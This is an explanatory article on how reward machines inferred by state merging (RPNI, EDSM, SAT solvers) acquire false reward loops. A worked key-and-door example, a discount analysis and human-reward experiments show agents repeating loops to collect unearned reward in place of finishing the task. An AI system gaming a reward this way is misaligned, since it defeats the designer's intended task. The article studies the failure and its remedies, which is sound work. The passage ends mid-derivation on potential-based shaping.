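# False reward loops in task automata learned by state merging

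## Task automata, rewards and state merging

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that tracks an agent's progress through a task. It reads task-relevant events that the agent can detect, such as picking up a key or entering a room, and its current state determines the reward for the next event. An engineer can write such a machine by hand, or a program can infer one from records of earlier attempts. A common method for inferring one is state merging, in which the program builds a tree that reproduces the records exactly, then joins states wherever no record shows that they differ. This can merge two different stages of the task into one state. An agent that uses the resulting machine may then expect or receive reward that the real task doesn't give.

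Most of these methods are older than their use with learning agents. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Oncina and García published RPNI, a fast merging algorithm, in 1992. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) describes the public contest that produced EDSM, an algorithm that chooses merges by the strength of the evidence for them. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines for reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian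 Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020), agents infer the automaton while learning to act.

### Rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and a reward that depends only on the latest step. Many ordinary tasks don't fit this model. Gaon and Brafman give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for one earlier and is still waiting. If the robot's state covers only the present moment, handing over a cup looks the same whether or not anyone ordered it, even though only an ordered cup earns the reward. A robot that ignores this may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes.

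The robot only has to remember whether an order is open. A stage is what has happened so far in the true task, as far as it affects future reward. The coffee task therefore has two stages, one with an order open and one without. A morning with five served orders and a morning with none leave the robot at the same stage.

### Reward machines and the product

A reward machine is this kind of memory in a fixed form. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, it consists of a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, a transition function δ and a reward output σ. When the machine is in state u and event e occurs, it moves to δ(u, e) and outputs the number σ(u, e). (Strictly, e is the set of everything relevant that holds at that step; papers also call it a label.) Computer scientists know a machine that emits an output on each transition as a Mealy machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues defined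 a more general kind that outputs a whole reward function at each step, but the version with plain numbers is enough here. The coffee task looks like this:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no order | request | order open | 0 |
| no order | delivery | no order | 0 |
| order open | request | order open | 0 |
| order open | delivery | no order | 1 |

In this machine, a request followed by a delivery gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the starting state. The robot can repeat this as long as people keep ordering, as the task intends. Toro Icarte and colleagues have a similar patrol task, which gives a reward each time the agent has visited four places in order. A cycle that gives a reward is therefore not an error in itself, and a program that infers reward machines in general has no reason to reject every such cycle. For tasks with a single reward, Xu and colleagues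 describe a narrower class of machines, which give a reward of 1 on entering a final state and in which a final state lies on no cycle except a self-loop with zero reward.

A reward machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the latest step. With more states, it can express any reward that depends on a regular pattern in the history, but no finite machine can keep an unbounded count of how often something has happened.

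The agent chooses actions based on both the environment's state s and the machine's state u. The decision process over these pairs is called the product. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the machine state that δ gives from u for the events at s′, and with probability zero otherwise. In the product, the reward again depends only on the latest step, so standard learning algorithms apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected reward in the product as in the original task with its machine.

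All of this assumes that the machine is correct. If one machine state stands for two stages, the pair (s, u) is identical in both, so the agent cannot act differently in them. QRM, the learning algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues propose, keeps separate value estimates for every machine state. After each step it updates all of them, using for each state the reward that the machine would have output there. A wrong reward on one transition can therefore affect the estimates for a machine state that the agent has not yet entered.

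### State merging, step by step

The input is a set of traces, each a sequence of events with the rewards received. In one trace, the coffee robot brings coffee that nobody ordered and gets a reward of 0. In another, it receives a request (reward 0), delivers a cup (1), and then delivers a second cup (0).

The program first builds the prefix tree, a tree-shaped machine with one state for every recorded beginning of a trace. Here that makes five states: the root, the state after "delivery", and the states after "request", "request, delivery" and "request, delivery, delivery". The tree fits the record perfectly and has nothing to offer for any other sequence. Merging is what makes it general. Most implementations organise the work with a core of accepted states and a fringe of candidates, which the literature colours red and blue. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive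 Learning*, lay the scheme out for several kinds of automaton, Mealy machines included. In outline:

1. Put the root in the core.
2. Let the fringe be all states that one transition from the core reaches and that are not yet in it.
3. Take a fringe state and tentatively join it with a core state.
4. Fold. If the joined state now has two transitions for the same event, join their targets as well, and carry on down the tree until every event again leads to one place.
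5. If two different recorded rewards now sit on the same transition, undo the merge and try the next core state. Otherwise the merge is allowed to stand.
6. If a fringe state clashes with every core state, move it into the core. Go on until the fringe is empty.

This works well on the coffee record. The state after "delivery" has no recorded future, so no rewards can conflict, and the program merges it with the root. The root now has a delivery transition that returns to itself and gives a reward of 0. The state after "request" also has a delivery transition, but its reward is 1. This conflicts with the root's reward of 0, so the program rejects the merge and adds the state to the core. It then merges the state after "request, delivery" with the root, since a delivery gives a reward of 0 from either, and folding merges the last state with them. The result is the machine in the table without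 the transition for a request while an order is already open, which the robot never recorded. Xu and colleagues' adaptation of RPNI to reward machines sends such missing transitions to a sink state whose output is "fixed but arbitrary".

Because of the self-loop, the machine now assigns a reward to two deliveries in a row without any request, a sequence that never occurred in the record. Soubki and Heinz (2023), in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, show the same effect with a tree over two letters. Merging a state with its own successor turns the step between them into a loop, so a tree that accepted finitely many strings becomes an automaton that accepts infinitely many. A learner has to generalize beyond its data in this way, and in the coffee example the generalization is correct.

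The basic procedure keeps two states separate only if merging them, with all the folding that follows, would create a conflict between two different recorded rewards. The simplest case is a distinguishing continuation, a sequence of events that earns different rewards from the two states. If the traces contain no such conflict, the merge is allowed, even without positive evidence that the two states behave alike.

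Without the unrequested delivery in the record, the root has no delivery transition, so the state after "request" merges with the root without a clash. The resulting machine rewards the first delivery whether or not anybody ordered coffee. This is a false merge, a merge of two states that belong to different stages of the true task. Here it produces a skipped prerequisite, where the machine gives a reward without an event that the task requires first.

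Lang and colleagues call most merges on sparse data "hopeful guesses" and warn that errors compound, because each merge constrains later ones. In the shortened coffee record, for example, the state after "request, delivery" belongs with the root, since no order is open in either. But the program can no longer merge them, because the false merge has given the root a delivery with reward 1. Gaon and Brafman also note that earlier wrong merges distort the final automaton more.

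Some implementations are stricter about which states can merge. In *Learning State Machines via Efficient Hashing of Future Traces*, Baumgartner and Verwer (2022) learn probabilistic automata from streams of data, and a state becomes a merge candidate only after a set number of sequences (100 in their experiments) have passed through it.

### RPNI and EDSM

RPNI and EDSM use the same procedure but differ in which merge they make first. RPNI tries the candidates in a fixed order, starting with the states closest to the root, and keeps the first merge that causes no contradiction. It treats a merge that passed a hundred comparisons the same as one that faced none. RPNI has been proven to find the correct automaton if the sample is rich enough, and Soubki and Heinz report that nobody has a comparable result for EDSM.

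EDSM scores the candidate merges and performs the highest-scoring one first. Lang and colleagues define the score for automata that accept or reject strings. A merge gets one point for each label that must be checked against another and matches it, and a conflict rules the merge out. For a reward machine, the labels would be recorded rewards. A merge with a score of zero is still valid, so the amount of evidence affects only the order of merges. On the shortened coffee record, EDSM with a core and a fringe starts with only one candidate pair, the false one, and merges it with a score of zero.

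Rodney Price, who devised EDSM, had a calculation behind it. Suppose a run makes m merges, each merge faces t independent comparisons, and each comparison exposes a false merge with probability p. A false merge then gets past all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, and for confidence d that the whole run is right one needs

t = log(1 − d^(1/m)) / log(1 − p).

For an automaton of 64 states over two symbols, m is at most 65. If p is 0.5, about ten comparisons per merge give a confidence of 0.93.

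Setting p to one half is fair for the contest's automata, whose labels came from coin flips, but it is probably far too high for many tasks. If a task gives a reward only once, at the end, nearly every recorded reward is zero, and comparing two zeros tests a merge very little. If p is one in twenty, the same confidence requires about 133 comparisons per merge. If there are no comparisons, a false merge is accepted whatever the value of p.

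Ordering merges by evidence helps a great deal. Lang and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,000 random problems, each with a target of about 64 states and 2,000 training strings. They chose this setting because it is near the limit of what EDSM can usually solve. An older merging algorithm with a fixed order reached 99% accuracy on 26 of the problems. EDSM with a core and a fringe did so on 311, and a slower version that considers far more pairs of states did so on 379. Small choices in the control loop also matter. It is better to move every unmergeable fringe state into the core before making any merge. Reversing that priority raised the median error from 0.4% to 39% on a set of similar but slightly easier problems.

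So even the best version failed on more than half of these problems. The problems used random automata rather than household tasks, and the learners saw one label per string, whereas an agent sees a reward at every step. But Soubki and Heinz also found modest results on 1,140 languages with more structure. EDSM did best overall, but with the largest training sets, RPNI, EDSM and a third merging algorithm averaged only 65.5% accuracy on tests where guessing would score 50%.

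### Searching for the smallest machine

False reward loops may arise because state merging is greedy, meaning that the algorithm never undoes a merge. The alternative is to search for the smallest machine that fits the traces, on the principle that the simplest explanation is the best. Xu and colleagues require a smallest machine for their proof that the agent ends up with an optimal policy.

The search is computationally hard. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, prove that the problem stays NP-complete for Mealy machines even when the data are a single run with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. In practice, programs use a SAT solver, which looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula. The program writes a formula that has a solution exactly when some machine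 with k states fits the traces, and raises k until the solver finds a solution.

Current exact tools typically build the same prefix tree that merging starts from and then minimise it, as Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) describe. Heule and Verwer, in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, treat the minimising as a colouring problem. Every state of the tree gets a colour, and each colour becomes one state of the final machine. Tree states whose labels contradict each other must have different colours. If two tree states share a colour, their successors on the same event must share one too, which is folding written as a constraint. Nothing else keeps two tree states apart, so the solver, like a merging algorithm, can group any states if doing so causes no contradiction, but it considers all the groupings at once.

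A solver that returns the smallest fitting machine can therefore make the same mistake on the coffee record. With both traces, the smallest machine has two states, which is the right number. But the state after the unrequested delivery has no recorded future, so it may take either colour. If it takes the colour of "order open", the machine still fits both traces but rewards every second unrequested delivery. RPNI avoided this only because it tried merging that state with the root first. With less data, preferring small machines can rule out the true one. If the record holds only one request and one rewarded delivery, a one-state machine that rewards every delivery fits it, so the solver must reject the true machine, which has two states.

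## A worked example: how merging puts a reward on a loop

In the coffee task, a machine that gives a reward on every lap is correct, because people keep ordering. Many tasks give a reward only once. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key (event k) and then open a door (event d). The first d after a k gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0, including every later visit to the door, with or without another key. The task has three stages, and each cell of the table gives the next stage and the reward.

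| Stage | k | d |
|---|---|---|
| not started | has key, 0 | not started, 0 |
| has key | has key, 0 | finished, 1 |
| finished | finished, 0 | finished, 0 |

Both events can recur, so the agent can pick up a key or open the door at any stage. Without this assumption, some of the errors below would do no harm. Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the same reward function if they differ only on event sequences that the environment doesn't permit. For example, if the door jammed permanently after being opened once, the reward a machine gives for opening it again wouldn't matter.

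The machines below come from running RPNI by hand, not from a published experiment, and readers can reproduce each one on paper.

### The order of merges

The calculation needs a fixed merge order, which not all descriptions of RPNI give. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) use RPNI to learn Mealy machines. Their program always picks the fringe state with the shortest history, breaking ties alphabetically, and merges it with a compatible core state. Their outline doesn't specify which core state the program tries first. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes the incomplete order as a possible limitation of RPNI.

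In *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms*, Guha, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) sort whole pairs of states to decide which merge to try first. Among a candidate's possible partners, the one with the shortest history comes first. The calculation here does the same, with k before d, so the program tries older core states before newer ones.

### One successful trace

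The first sample contains one successful trace, kd, with rewards 0 and 1. Its prefix tree is a chain of three states: the root, the state after k, and the state after kd. The root becomes the core state A.

The program first tries to merge the state after k with A. A has a recorded k but no recorded d, while the state after k has a recorded d but no recorded k. There are no two rewards to compare, so the merge stands. The state after kd has no recorded future at all, and it merges with A as well. One state remains:

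| State | k | d |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, 0 | A, 1 |

This machine fits the sample because it gives 0 for k and 1 for the d that follows. But it also gives 1 for every other d, so the agent can skip the key and collect the reward again each time it opens the door. The self-loop on d is a false reward loop, a cycle in the learned machine that gives a positive total reward each time round although the true task does not.

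Gaon and Brafman describe how such a loop arises in automata that accept a history if it earned the reward and reject it otherwise. If the program merges the empty history with the history a, the merged state has a transition on a that leads back to itself. If the record contains the history aa, it must then belong to the same state. If the empty history was accepting, the automaton now also accepts a, aa and every longer run of a's. In a reward machine, the reward is attached to the transition. When the program merges the state after kd with A, where the rewarded transition starts, that transition becomes a loop and keeps its reward.

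Merging is meant to create loops where a pattern repeats in the data (Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer, 2017, *Human in the Loop*), but nothing repeats in this sample.

### Adding a visit without the key

An agent that plans with this machine goes straight to the door and receives no reward. Its trace, d with reward 0, is a counterexample, meaning a trace whose observed rewards contradict the current machine. Suppose the program adds this trace to the sample and starts again.

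The root now has a recorded d with reward 0, and the state after k has a recorded d with reward 1, so the program can't merge them. The state after k becomes a second core state, B. The state after d has no recorded future and merges with A, which is correct because the agent still hasn't started. The state after kd has no recorded future either, so the program merges it with A, the first state it tries.

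| State | k | d |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, 0 | A, 0 |
| B | no record | A, 1 |

The machine fits both traces. A single d leaves it in A with reward 0, and kd takes it through B with rewards 0 and 1. The agent can no longer skip the key. But the rewarded d leads back to A, so A now represents both "not started" and "finished", and every repeat of kd earns another reward of 1.

One recorded reward was enough to block the earlier merge. Von Berg and Aichernig give a similar example, in which three short traces form a tree of six states. One merge and the folding that follows combine four of those states. Changing a single output in the traces prevents that merge.

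If k stands for a request and d for a delivery, this is the machine that merging correctly found for the coffee task. Both tasks would have produced the same two traces, so no program that returns a single machine can be right about both tasks from those traces alone.

Every smallest machine that fits this sample also has a false reward loop, so a SAT solver searching for the smallest machine would return one with such a loop. Two states are enough to fit the traces. In any two-state machine that fits, k leads from A to B, and d from B gives a reward of 1. After that d, the machine is in either A or B. From B the agent can collect another reward with d, and from A it can do so with k and then d.

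The table also has a gap, because the agent has never picked up a second key before opening the door. In Xu and colleagues' variant of RPNI, this transition would lead to the sink state, where either choice of output would cause an error that doesn't come from a merge. If a programmer chose 1, picking up two keys would start an endless series of rewards. If the programmer chose 0, the machine would wrongly withhold the reward for k, k, d.

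### Adding a second lap

An agent that uses the two-state machine will repeat the loop. In the true task, the second lap gives no reward. The resulting trace, kdkd with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0, is direct evidence against the loop.

The run starts as before. The program cannot merge the state after k with A, so that state becomes B, and the state after d merges with A. The program then tries merging the state after kd with A. Both states have a recorded k transition with reward 0, so folding must join the states those transitions lead to. These are B, where d gives reward 1, and the state after kdk, where d gives reward 0. Because the new trace makes these rewards conflict, the program undoes the merge that caused the loop in the earlier run.

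Next the program tries merging the state after kd with B. B has a recorded d but no recorded k, and the state after kd has a recorded k but no recorded d, so there is nothing to compare and the merge stands. The rewarded d now leads from B back to B. The program then merges the state after kdk with A, since a d from either gives 0, and folding merges the last state as well.

| State | k | d |
|---|---|---|
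| A | B, 0 | A, 0 |
| B | A, 0 | B, 1 |

On the long trace, the first k leads to B with reward 0, and the d gives 1. The next k leads back to A with reward 0, and the last d gives 0 there. The two shorter traces also fit.

The new machine is worse than the one it replaces, because its loop gives a reward after every event instead of every two. After one k, every d gives a reward until the agent picks up another key. This happens even though the new trace recorded a failed attempt to repeat the reward. The program avoided one wrong merge for the state after kd but made another.

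Every smallest machine for these three traces has the one-event loop, so greedy merging isn't the cause. Two states are still enough for the sample, and the conflict just described shows that the rewarded d can't lead to A. In a two-state machine, it must therefore lead back to B.

### Adding a second visit to the door

The agent now picks up a key, opens the door and opens it again, producing the trace kdd with rewards 0, 1, 0. With this trace in the sample, the state after kd has a recorded reward of 0 for d. That state conflicts with B directly and still conflicts with A through folding, so the program moves it into the core as C. The machine now has three states for the first time, the same as the number of stages in the task.

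Two fringe states are left, and both belong to the finished stage. The program first tries merging the state after kdk with A. In both states, d gives 0, so the merge stands. The state after kdd has nothing recorded after it and also merges with A.

| State | k | d |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, 0 | A, 0 |
| B | no record | C, 1 |
| C | A, 0 | A, 0 |

All four traces fit. A single d stays in A and gives 0. The trace kd ends in C with rewards 0 and 1. From C, either d or k gives 0 and leads to A, where the last d of kdkd also gives 0.

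Both transitions out of C lead back to the start, so the agent can repeat k, d, d or k, d, k and receive a reward of 1 each time. The machine marks the task as finished for exactly one event.

The program could have learned the right machine by joining each fringe state with C in the last two merges. This would have caused no conflict and would have made "finished" permanent. It used A instead because A is older. EDSM, which ranks merges by the number of matching rewards, would have ranked A and C equally for the state after kdk, because merging that state with either one compares only one pair of zeros.

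Leaving aside the unrecorded second key, 18 three-state machines fit the record. All of them must send k from A to B and the rewarded d from B to C. The d from A may lead to any of the three states, because the record contains nothing after that history. The k from C may lead to A or C, but not to B, because the next d would then be rewarded. The d from C may lead to any state, which gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 machines. Of these, 15 contain a false reward loop. The other three avoid one because both transitions from C lead back to C, and only one of those three also has the correct d from A.

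Two other sensible merge orders produce the two remaining machines from the same four traces. In the first, the program tries newer core states first. Both fringe states then merge with C, so a finished task stays finished. But earlier in the run, the program merges the state after d with B, because that history has no recorded future either. An agent that opens the door twice without any key then receives a reward of 1, once. The second order also moves all unmergeable states into the core before merging anything, a rule that worked better for Lang and colleagues. The state after d then merges with C instead, so an early visit to the door ends the task in the machine, and a later k and d earn no reward.

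The next counterexample doesn't repair the machine either. An agent that tries a second lap of k, d, d produces the trace kddkd, with a reward only for the first d. When the program merges in the original order again, it can no longer send the d transition from C to A, and sends it to B instead. After a key, every other d then earns a reward, so the loop is now two events long instead of three. The program needs more traces than these to learn the right machine.

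### A perfect fit and a wrong machine

The procedure guarantees that each machine reproduces every reward in its sample. A developer who checks the finished machine against the training traces will therefore always find full agreement, which is no evidence that the machine is right.

The size of the machine isn't much of a check either. In this example, RPNI returns the smallest automaton that fits each sample, with one, two, two and three states, although Guha and colleagues remark that it need not do so in general. Even a developer who knew that the task has three stages, and stopped as soon as the machine had three states, would have accepted the one that rewards k, d, d.

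The number of rewards the program compared is more informative. Over the four runs, the program accepts ten merges, not counting those that folding forces, and seven of them are false. Five of the false merges involve no comparison, and the other two each pass a single comparison between two zeros. The three correct merges all join A and the state after d, each in a different run, and they involve no comparison either. A rule that rejected every merge without a comparison would therefore have blocked correct merges here as well as false ones.

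Each new trace ruled out the mistake that had produced it, and the agent would have found most of these traces by following the machine it had learned. But the machines did not get steadily closer to the true task. The length of the shortest rewarded loop went from one event to two, back to one, and then to three.

### Why "not started" and "finished" look alike

A single d distinguishes "has key" from the other two stages, because it gives a reward of 1 in "has key" and 0 otherwise. No single event distinguishes "not started" from "finished", because k and d both give 0 from either stage. Of the four two-event sequences, only kd distinguishes them. It gives a total reward of 1 from "not started" and 0 from "finished", while kk, dk and dd give 0 from both.

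From "finished", every continuation gives a reward of 0, however long it is. From "not started", a continuation gives a reward unless all its d's come before all its k's. Of the 2ⁿ sequences of n events, n + 1 have this form and so can't separate the two stages. That is 2 of 2 for one event, 3 of 4 for two events and 6 of 32 for five. An agent that acts at random for long enough will therefore usually produce a sequence that could separate them.

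The program compares recorded futures, so the traces must show what k, d earns both at the start and after the task is finished. Many records have plenty of examples from the start but few from after the finish. If an episode ends when the agent gets its reward, the finished stage has no recorded future, and nothing in the traces prevents the program from merging it with the start.

A trace that continues after the reward may distinguish only some of the finished-stage states from the start. In the largest of the four samples, the histories kd, kdk, kdd and kdkd all belong to the finished stage, but each has its own state in the prefix tree. The trace kdkd shows that the state after kd differs from the start, but it doesn't show this for the state after kdk, whose only recorded future is a single d with reward 0. Until the program merges these two states, the evidence about the first doesn't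 prevent the second from being merged with the start. This is why the three-state machine is in the finished stage immediately after the rewarded d but leaves it one event later.

This confusion is likely in other cases too, because when a task gives only one reward, short continuations earn no reward from either its beginning or its end. The more steps the task requires before the reward, the longer a continuation must be to tell the two states apart. If a third event were required between the key and the door, for example, no two-event continuation would distinguish them.

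### Repeats and skips

A false merge can make a machine give too much reward in two ways, depending on which original state's behaviour the merged state takes on. If the record covers an event in only one of the original states, the machine responds to that event in the same way in the other.

If the machine treats a later stage as an earlier one, the agent can repeat the steps in between and collect any reward on the way again. We call this a repeat. A skipped prerequisite occurs when the machine treats an earlier stage as a later one and gives the agent credit for an event that never happened. One merged state can cause both errors. In the one-state machine, A stands for all three stages and responds to d as if the agent always had the key, so the agent can earn the reward for opening the door without first getting the key, and can earn it again each time it reopens the door.

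| Sample | True stage | Treated as | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| kd | not started | has key | skip: the first d pays without a key |
| kd | finished | has key | repeat: every further d pays |
| kd, d | finished | not started | repeat: every lap of k, d pays |
| kd, d, kdkd | finished, just after the paid d | has key | repeat: every further d pays |
| kd, d, kdkd | finished, after one more k | not started | repeat: another k makes d pay again |
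| kd, d, kdkd, kdd | finished, after one more event | not started | repeat: every lap of k, d, d or k, d, k pays |

A trace that goes straight to the door exposes the skip, and an agent can produce one within its first few steps. To expose a repeat, the agent has to finish the task and then keep going. In the example, adding the single trace d removed the skip permanently, at least with the merge order used here, but two further traces did not remove the repeats.

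The two errors also differ in how much unearned reward they can give the agent. A skip on its own may give it only once, as in the machine that rewards two visits to the door without a key. A repeat can give it again and again, and whether this draws the agent away from the real task depends on how the loop's reward compares with the reward for finishing.

Some false merges lead to neither. If no reward lies between the two stages, treating the later one as the earlier one may only set the agent back. If the machine treats "not started" as "finished", it fails to give a reward that the true task would give. One of the alternative merge orders produced this error after an early visit to the door. The error is tolerable because the agent can still earn the reward by fetching the key first.

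### Sparse data in published examples

The samples here are tiny, and a real program would have many more traces. But the mechanism depends on which futures the record covers, and larger records have gaps too. Waga and colleagues describe the problem in their work on safe exploration, where an agent learns an automaton of its surroundings and uses it to avoid dangerous actions. They expect false merges especially early in training, when the program has few traces. In their setting, a false merge often makes a safe action look dangerous, so the agent avoids something it should have tried. Their automaton is then too strict, unlike the key-and-door machine, which the same kind of error makes too generous.

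von Berg and Aichernig give an example with a few hundred traces. They simulate a car whose owner can lock or unlock it and open or close its door, with an alarm that sometimes fails to notice that the door has closed. From 200 traces of 10 to 20 random inputs each, they learn probabilistic automata with several merging methods. A standard method returns a machine with one state too few or too many, which they put down to overly aggressive merging, a known problem when data are scarce. A version that also ranks merges by evidence comes closer to the true structure, but its initial state has a self-loop. That loop must be false, because every input changes either the lock or the door, so no single input can leave the car as it was.

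## When repeating the loop pays more than finishing the task

Whether an agent stays in a false reward loop depends partly on how much it values later reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually sets this. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 counts as 0.99 after one step and about 0.37 after a hundred.

### The value of a loop

Suppose one lap takes L steps and gives the rewards r₀, r₁, …, r_(L−1). The discounted reward of the lap is

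R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(L−1) r_(L−1).

After the lap the agent is back where it started, L steps later. The value V of looping forever is therefore the value of one lap plus the same V again, discounted by L steps:

V = R + γ^L V, so V = R / (1 − γ^L).

If the agent needs a few unrewarded steps to reach the loop, each of them multiplies this value by γ once more.

The table applies the formula to the four key-and-door machines at γ = 0.99, assuming each event takes one step. The last column gives the value of the same behaviour in the true task, where the best possible is 0.99.

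| Sample | Best behaviour in the machine | Value in the machine | Value in the true task |
|---|---|---|---|
| kd | d, d, d, … | 100 | 0 |
| kd, d | k, d, k, d, … | 49.75 | 0.99 |
| kd, d, kdkd | k, d, d, d, … | 99 | 0.99 |
| kd, d, kdkd, kdd | k, d, d, k, d, d, … | 33.3 | 0.99 |

In the last three rows, the agent picks up the key and opens the door in its first two steps, so it completes the real task before it starts wasting time. In the first row, it never fetches the key, so it earns nothing. Repeating the loop does most of its harm when the agent has something better to do.

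### A loop against a finishing bonus

Suppose the door is one part of a longer task, which gives a bonus of 10 at the end and then stops. If the bonus is 20 steps away, its discounted value is 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. The loop in the three-state machine is worth 33.3, even though each lap gives a reward of only 1. The bonus would have to be more than about 40.8 for finishing to be the better choice.

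Repeating a lap is worth less when the lap is longer. If each lap gives a reward of 1 on its last step, repeating an 11-step lap has a value of 8.6, which is more than the bonus, but repeating a 12-step lap has a value of 7.9, which is less. The walking distance between the key and the door can therefore decide whether the same false merge makes looping worth more than the bonus.

The agent could also do some laps first and finish later. If F is the value of finishing now, then n laps followed by finishing are worth

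(1 − γ^(nL)) V + γ^(nL) F.

This is a weighted average of V and F, and more laps put more weight on V. If V is larger, one more lap is always better, so the agent never finishes the task. If F is larger, the agent should leave the loop at once.

Lowering the discount factor γ may not make finishing the task worth more than looping, because it reduces the value of the distant bonus as well as the value of the loop. For the three-step loop and this bonus, looping is worth more at every γ above zero.

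A penalty for each step works better, because an agent that loops forever keeps incurring it. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of c per step lowers the return from looping by 100c but the return from finishing by only about 19c. A penalty of 0.01 changes little, leaving returns of 32.3 for looping and 8.0 for finishing. The agent switches to finishing once the penalty exceeds about 0.31. At 0.32, a lap still has a net reward of 0.04 before discounting, but looping returns less than finishing and collecting the bonus.

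A fixed episode length limits the total reward. In an episode of 60 steps without discounting, repeating the three-step loop gives 20 and going straight to the finish gives 10. An agent that can see how many steps remain earns 23 by completing 13 laps and then finishing. The time limit gets this agent to finish the task, but only after looping, which the designer didn't want. An agent that can't see how many steps remain can't time the switch, and may loop until the episode ends.

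### Positive circuits

In experiments where human trainers provide the reward, learning agents do sometimes repeat a loop instead of finishing the task. Knox and Stone (2014) call this the "positive circuits" problem in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In their experiments, a person watches an agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. A program fits a model to these signals, and the agent uses the model's predictions as its reward. People tend to give more reward than punishment, so at least one route that returns to its starting point is likely to have a positive total reward.

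With a discount factor of γ = 1, repeating a loop with positive total reward has infinite value. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the best policy never reaches it, however large the goal reward. With γ = 0.99, a loop that averages a reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may still be more than any route to the goal.

Knox and Stone tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They took reward models from 19 trainers and had agents learn from each for 4,000 episodes, cutting off any episode after 400 steps. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. They examined five of the agents at γ = 1, and each went round roughly the same circuit until time ran out. For every model, the agent collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 but did worse at the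 task.

The trainers in that test had taught agents that cared only about immediate reward, and they might have pressed the keys differently for far-sighted ones. A second experiment removed this mismatch by having 42 people train agents in a small maze, with each agent using the discount factor under test. Performance again fell as γ rose. Knox and Stone's earlier account of the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reports that 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one circuit with a positive total reward. Even among trainers who gave mostly punishment, half had created one.

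The same calculation applies to any learned reward, although these reward models weren't automata. One remedy, having agents value only immediate reward, is harder to carry over. It worked well in these episodic tasks because trainers praised individual good moves. A reward machine that gives no reward until the door opens gives such an agent no guidance before then.

The other remedy was to send the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and let it keep collecting reward. Finishing then no longer meant giving up all later reward, and performance in the maze was generally high for any discount factor below 1. In the example with the bonus, restarting the task would make finishing part of a rewarded loop, 21 steps long and worth 43.0. That is more than the three-step loop's 33.3, but less than the one-event loop's value of at least 99.

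### Four conditions for an exploit

A false reward loop in a learned machine can draw an agent away from its task only if four conditions hold.

1. **The agent can walk the loop in the product.** The environment has to return to a suitable state along with the machine. If the agent can take the key only once, the loops that need a fresh k on every lap stop after the first. This disarms the two-state machine learned from kd and d, and the three-state machine. It doesn't disarm the two machines that reward every d in a row, because the agent can keep reopening the door. The environment needn't return to exactly the same state. In tasks with continuous positions, as Knox and Stone note, an agent can revisit the same region by a slightly different path each time.

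2. **A lap has a positive net reward.** All costs count here, including those that come from outside the machine. If the key and the door are ten steps apart and each step costs 0.1, a round trip costs 2 and earns 1, so the agent has no reason to repeat it. A positive lap is necessary but not always enough, since the loop must also be worth more than finishing.

3. **The episode doesn't end when the task is finished.** If opening the door with the key ends the episode, the agent never gets a second lap. The protection covers only loops that pass through the finish. When the loop lies earlier in the task, ending the episode at the finish gives the agent a reason to stay away from it, as in the maze.

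4. **The learned machine's reward drives the policy.** If the agent learns from the environment's own rewards and uses the machine only as memory, the second lap gives 0 and the agent's estimates fall. The agent may still try a second lap to no purpose, but it doesn't find an endless supply of reward.

Designers often settle the third condition when they define the machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) includes terminal states, which end the episode and stop any further reward. A machine for a never-ending task has no terminal states. *Lecture 2* (Alechina and Logan) describes "task completion" machines, which give a nonzero reward only on entering a terminal state. Such a machine has no rewarded loop, because it can't leave the terminal state after giving the reward.

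A merging program can infer a terminal state only if the traces mark where the task ended and the program uses that mark when merging states. If it instead merges the finished stage with the start, the resulting loop is harmless as long as every episode stops at the reward. If someone uses the same automaton in an environment where the episode continues, an agent can repeat the loop to collect the reward again.

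Many programs meet the fourth condition because they never compare the machine's reward with an outside reward. In the standard algorithm that Alechina and Logan set out, the agent observes the next state, and the program then looks up the reward in the machine. A program that learns the machine from observed rewards can make the comparison, and a mismatch on the second pass through the loop gives it a counterexample.

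### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn when the task's own rewards are rare, a practice called shaping. Careless shaping can create loops of its own. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of it leaves the best policy unchanged. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the result. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

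F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over several steps, these terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), and the second, discounted by one step, contributes −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂). After L steps, only the two ends remain:

γ^L Φ(s_L) − Φ(s₀).

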